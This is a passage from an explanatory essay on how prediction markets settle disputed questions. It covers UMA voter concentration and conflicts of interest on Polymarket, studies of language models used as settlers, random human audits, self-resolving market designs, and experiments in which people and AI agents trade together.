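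Suspicion fell on a voter called BornTooLate.eth, who held about 1.3 million UMA tokens and was one of the five largest stakers. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* reports that this voter chose YES and that nobody seems to have made much money from the ruling, so the motive is unclear. Traders called the vote an attack, and it may have been one, but the voter could also have misread the news or voted with the expected majority.

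Polymarket accepted that the market had settled too early, but denied that this was a "market failure" and refused refunds. Someone who had bought 1,000 NO contracts at 91 cents lost $910 despite being right. The ruling also corrupted the forecasting record. A 9% forecast should have earned an excellent Brier score of 0.008, but it scored 0.83 under the official outcome. An operator who retrained an agent on that outcome would have trained it to assign higher probabilities to deals that hadn't happened.

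Polymarket promised clearer rules, and in May 2025 UMA began showing Polymarket's clarifications to voters in its voting app. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* describes a managed version of the system that UMA has also built. This version keeps proposals and disputes but adds administrative controls, including a list of approved proposers, adjustable bonds and a way to pause a market before anyone proposes an outcome. Polymarket's user guide still says that anyone can propose. These changes may prevent some careless proposals, but they leave the final vote with the same token holders.

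### Voters with large holdings or bets of their own

UMA's voters submit their votes in secret and reveal them later, so that they can't copy each other. Those who vote against the majority lose some of their tokens. This penalty is meant to encourage honesty, but if voters don't expect each other to be honest, it encourages them to vote for whichever outcome they think the majority will choose.

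Suppose a voter believes the right answer is NO but sees a 70% chance that the majority will vote YES. If voters in the minority lose $1,000, this voter expects to lose $700 by voting NO and $300 by voting YES. A large holder can create that expectation by announcing a vote early. Barron's (2026) describes a market on Trump and Xi whose price seemed to move because a voter with roughly 10% of the vote announced a YES vote on Discord.

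A few wallets can decide the result. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain prediction markets, found that the top five UMA wallets controlled 45.6% of votes and the top 13 more than 65%, enough to pass a ruling. It also warns that a successful attack could lower the token's price and make the next attack cheaper. If an attacker spends $20 million on tokens and their price then halves, the attacker loses $10 million on the tokens but still profits if the ruling wins them $15 million elsewhere. The next attacker could buy the same number of votes for $10 million.

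Voters can also have money on the outcome. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* analysis that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had a direct stake in the result. Barron's sampled 50 markets settled by a UMA vote and found voters with active bets in 36 of them (72%). The rates may differ because the two analyses covered different disputes or matched wallets to accounts differently, so the true rate is uncertain.

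In every case Barron's found, the voters' rulings matched their bets. This doesn't prove dishonesty, because people bet on what they believe, but the incentive to rule falsely can be large. If a voter holds 50,000 YES contracts and has a 20% chance of casting the deciding votes, voting YES is worth $10,000 on average, ten times the penalty in the example above.

UMA could bar people from voting on markets where they have bets, as courts bar judges from cases in which they have a stake. Traders could evade the ban by betting from another wallet. A voter known as Scout raised another objection after a group of UMA voters expelled him over manipulation allegations, telling the *Journal* that the alternative to conflicted traders was "morons with no conflict of interest". People with money on a question do tend to know more about it, but they could supply evidence without voting.

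### When the rule itself is in doubt

Traders can feel cheated even when a vote is nearly unanimous. In June 2026, UMA's voters had to decide whether Strategy, a company with large bitcoin holdings, had sold any bitcoin by 31 May. The company disclosed on 1 June that it had sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May. That day, Polymarket stated in a note added to the market that confirmation after the deadline did not count. According to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026), 98.6% of voting power then supported NO.

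Concentrated voting power explains little here, because the voters were applying the rule as Polymarket had clarified it. Under Polymarket's rules, a clarification can't change a question's fundamental intent, and traders disagreed about whether this one did. An AI agent that correctly predicted the sale would have lost its stake, even though a reviewer of its reasoning record could have found no error in how it read the original question. The research firm Galaxy proposed locking the criteria when a market opens. That would prevent late changes but leave no way to repair a rule that turned out to be unclear.

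Many of these disputes are about what ordinary words mean. One was over whether an interim agreement was a "permanent" end to hostilities (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). In 2025, a market with more than $200 million in trades depended on whether President Zelenskyy's jacket and trousers were a "suit". Voters can't settle such questions by finding more facts.

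### AI systems as settlers

Settling a question should be easier than forecasting it, because the event has already happened. Kota tested this on 1,189 Kalshi questions, using a small OpenAI model, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. (Kota calls the OpenAI model GPT-5 Nano in the thesis's text and GPT-4o in its tables.) Each model received the same search results and gave a ruling with a confidence level.

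The best single model agreed with Kalshi's ruling on 82.42% of questions. A vote weighted by the models' confidence raised this to 83.43%, or about 12 more questions. The gain was small because the models tended to be wrong on the same questions. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time.

| Topic | Questions | Weighted vote correct |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 30 | 93.3% |
| Sports | 269 | 92.9% |
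| Elections | 80 | 91.3% |
| Politics | 311 | 79.4% |
| Cryptocurrency | 59 | 66.1% |
| Companies | 50 | 58.0% |

The cryptocurrency result is due more to the evidence than to judgement, because a price feed could settle many of those questions exactly and a web search often can't.

Accuracy fell to 76.11% when the models debated by reading each other's reasons and could then change their rulings. Kota attributes the drop to correct models changing their rulings after reading confident arguments from mistaken ones.

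The most useful result is a way to divide the work between models and people. All three models agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and they were right on 97.87% of those. An exchange that used the models for those questions would have settled about 559 with 12 mistakes and sent the other 630 to people. On those 630, the models' vote was right only about 71% of the time. Accuracy might be lower on new questions, because Kota measured it on the same questions used to compare possible cut-offs. The exchange would still need an appeal process for the 12 wrong settlements.

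Disputed markets are a harder test. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) asked five models to rule on 259 disputed Polymarket markets using only information from before UMA's decision. DeepSeek V3.1 matched UMA most often, on 89.58% of the markets, and the weakest model matched it on 71.43%. These figures measure agreement with UMA rather than accuracy, so a model that ruled correctly on the Ukraine market would have scored lower for it. The researchers also relied on instructions to keep later information out of the searches, so some models may have seen reports of the ruling.

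Wen and colleagues then tested whether models could predict disputes from a market's rules. The best model correctly classified 57% of 1,098 markets, half of which had led to disputes, compared with 50% for guessing. Exchanges therefore can't rely on these models to find badly worded questions before trading begins.

Stronger models than these were available by late 2026 and would probably make fewer factual mistakes, but using the same model to trade and to settle would still be risky. In the transport bill example, the agent overlooked the governor's signature. If the exchange's settler runs on the same model, it could make the same mistake and pay the agent for it.

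People therefore still have to decide what an ambiguous rule means, whether an appeal should succeed, and whether a source can be trusted. CJR's *Polymarket's AI Is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026) reports that AI-written news timelines on Polymarket's website referred to news stories that did not exist. A settler that relied on those timelines could base a ruling on an invented event.

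### Checking a random sample

Some questions, such as whether a scientific paper contains a serious error, take people a lot of work to answer. *AI as the Engine, Humans as the Steering Wheel* (2025), by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, outlines a way to reduce that work. AI systems compete to predict the verdict that a trusted group of people would give, and the group judges only a small sample of the questions. The AI systems can't predict which questions the group will judge, so they have a reason to answer all of them carefully.

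Suppose there are 1,000 questions and a human verdict costs $200. Checking all of them would cost $200,000, while checking a random 5% would cost $10,000 on average.

If the exchange checks 5% of markets and refunds everyone in the rest, a mistaken trader's expected loss is 20 times smaller, so stakes must be 20 times larger to restore it. In the earlier example of an automated market maker with b = 100, a trader who wrongly pushed the price from 0.50 to 0.60 had an expected loss of $2.04. With 5% checking, this falls to 10 cents unless the sponsor raises b to 2,000.

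The larger stakes don't increase the sponsor's expected bill, because the sponsor pays out in only one market in 20. But the same purchase now costs a trader $446 instead of $22.31, and making it in all 1,000 markets takes about $446,000. Small operators couldn't afford this, so saving on verification this way would reduce competition.

The exchange must draw the sample after trading ends, using a random number that nobody could predict. Otherwise an operator could trade carefully in the markets that will be checked and manipulate the rest.

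Random checks suit automated traders because programs repeat their mistakes. Suppose an exchange checks 50 of 1,000 questions at random. If a program makes the same error on 20 questions, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them is checked, and with 59 questions the chance is 95%. But a manipulator who needs to distort only one price has a 95% chance of escaping. The exchange could therefore check more of the markets where a false price would do the most harm. It might use 25 of its 50 checks on the 100 most important questions and 25 on the other 900. Stakes would then need to be 4 times as large in the first group, and 36 times as large in the second, as they would if every question were checked.

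Fifty verdicts give only a rough measure of accuracy. If an agent is right on 80% of them, its true rate could easily be anywhere from about 69% to 91%. An exchange would need verdicts from many rounds to compare two good agents.

### Markets that settle on later reports

Even an expensive investigation would not settle some questions, or would settle them too late to be useful. Siddarth Srinivasan, Ezra Karger and Yiling Chen designed a market for such questions in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023). Traders report probabilities one after another, and the market has a fixed chance of closing after each report. The last report then takes the place of the outcome.

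If a trader moves the probability from p0 to p and the final report is r, the trader receives

b[r ln(p/p0) + (1 − r) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p0))]

This is the average profit the trader would make from a logarithmic market maker if the event's true chance were r. With b = 100, a trader who moves the probability from 0.50 to 0.60 gains $6.07 if the final report is 0.70 and loses $6.10 if it is 0.40.

The last trader has seen all the earlier reports and has some information of their own, so their report is usually the best estimate available. An honest trader should expect this final report to equal their own estimate on average, so reporting that estimate is their most profitable choice. A dishonest trader could try to pull the final report towards their own by misleading later traders. The mechanism therefore needs enough new information to arrive between a report and the end of the market, and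 it pays the last few traders a flat fee. Under these and other conditions, the researchers prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest.

The proof doesn't rule out other equilibria, and it doesn't protect against shared mistakes. Suppose fifty copies of one model all put the chance at 60% when it is really 50%. The first copy moves the probability from 50% to 60%, the last one reports 60%, and the first earns $2.01. In a market that settled on the real outcome, the first copy's expected loss would have been $2.04.

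Random human checks would catch that error, as long as the human verifiers don't share it. These checks are the better choice whenever a person can judge the question at a reasonable cost. Using later reports to settle the question makes more sense when nobody can, and when the traders come from varied sources and use different models.

### What reviewers miss

When AI traders are paid for predicting a human verdict, they have to predict the verifier's mistakes as well. Suppose a claim has a 70% chance of being true, and a reviewer accepts all true claims but also 20% of false ones. The chance that the reviewer accepts the claim is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 76%. A well-informed market would price the claim at 76 cents, and a reader who took that price as the chance that the claim is true would overestimate it by 6 percentage points.

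Fluent explanations can cause this kind of mistake, as *Arguments that Alter Minds* found when people rated implausible answers. Reviewers should therefore record their own verdict before reading the agent's reasons. They can then read the reasons to look for evidence they missed, and any change of mind will be on record. An exchange could also mix in questions with known answers to measure how often each reviewer is wrong.

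A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. If each is wrong on 10% of questions, both are wrong on 1% when their mistakes are unrelated, but on 5.5% when their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5. Reviewers who consult the same chatbot or read the same AI-written summary are likely to be closer to the 5.5% case.

Careful review is slow. Chepkova reports more than 1,150 disputed Polymarket markets between January and mid-May 2026, or about eight a day. If each took four hours to review, they would keep four people busy every day of the week. A large exchange can afford that, but the money at stake is locked while the reviewers work, and a verdict that arrives four days later is too late for someone who needed the forecast sooner. Reviewers can't realistically judge individual trades in five-minute contracts.

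### People and agents in the same market

People can also correct agents by trading against them, without waiting for a verdict. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 30 published social science findings. Traders bet on whether each finding would hold up when other researchers repeated the study. The repeat studies already had results, but these were not yet public.

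The agents were simple programs rather than language models. The research team had trained them on 402 earlier replications, using 41 features of each paper, such as its statistics and where it was published. In the mixed markets, which ran in April 2023, the agents traded for 12 hours alongside researchers from the relevant field. The study's 97 human participants each had $25 per market, while each agent had $500, enough that it never ran out.

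Fifteen of the findings also had a market with only human traders. The table gives the average gap between the final price and the outcome (1 or 0), so a price of 0.50 would score 0.50.

| Field | People only | People and agents | Agents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 0.378 | 0.523 | 0.528 |
| Economics | 0.414 | 0.411 | 0.452 |
| Sociology | 0.536 | 0.424 | 0.472 |
| Average | 0.443 | 0.453 | 0.484 |

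Adding people to the agents' markets reduced the average error by about 3 points. But people did slightly better without the agents, so the averages don't support Chakravorti and colleagues' conclusion that mixed markets consistently matched or beat the alternatives. The advantage of people-only markets may be larger than these averages show. For one sociology market, the paper lists a final price of 0.23 for the people but records their prediction as "replicated", so one entry must be wrong. If the price was 0.77, the people's average error falls to 0.407.

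In the other three fields, which had no markets with only people, adding people helped in political science (0.386 compared with 0.480) and hurt in marketing and education. Across all 30 findings, the mixed markets picked the right side 16 times. The agents alone picked it 17 times, because they predicted that every finding would replicate and 17 did.

None of these forecasts was very good. Across the 15 comparable markets, the average Brier scores were 0.262 for agents alone, 0.258 for mixed groups and 0.244 for people alone, all close to the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast would get. With so few markets, the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance.

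The difference in budgets may explain why people didn't correct the agents more. The agents had enough money to keep trading to the end despite their mistakes, so their losses didn't reduce their influence, and people had only $25 each to trade against them. A fairer test of human correction would give people larger budgets and let the agents run out of money.

An earlier experiment had a more encouraging result. In *Making Business Predictions by Combining Human and Machine Intelligence in Prediction Markets* (2011), Yiftach Nagar and Thomas Malone had people and neural networks bet on whether the next play in an American football game would be a run or a pass. Markets that combined them were more accurate than markets with only people or only machines. The people could add information that the statistics left out, such as how the players lined up.

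People contribute less to a market if they take their opinions from its agents. Chakravorti and colleagues cite research by Fügener and others in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but could make the group's combined judgement worse, because it made their views less varied. If people are meant to correct the agents, the market's operators should therefore ask them for a forecast before showing them the agents' forecasts.
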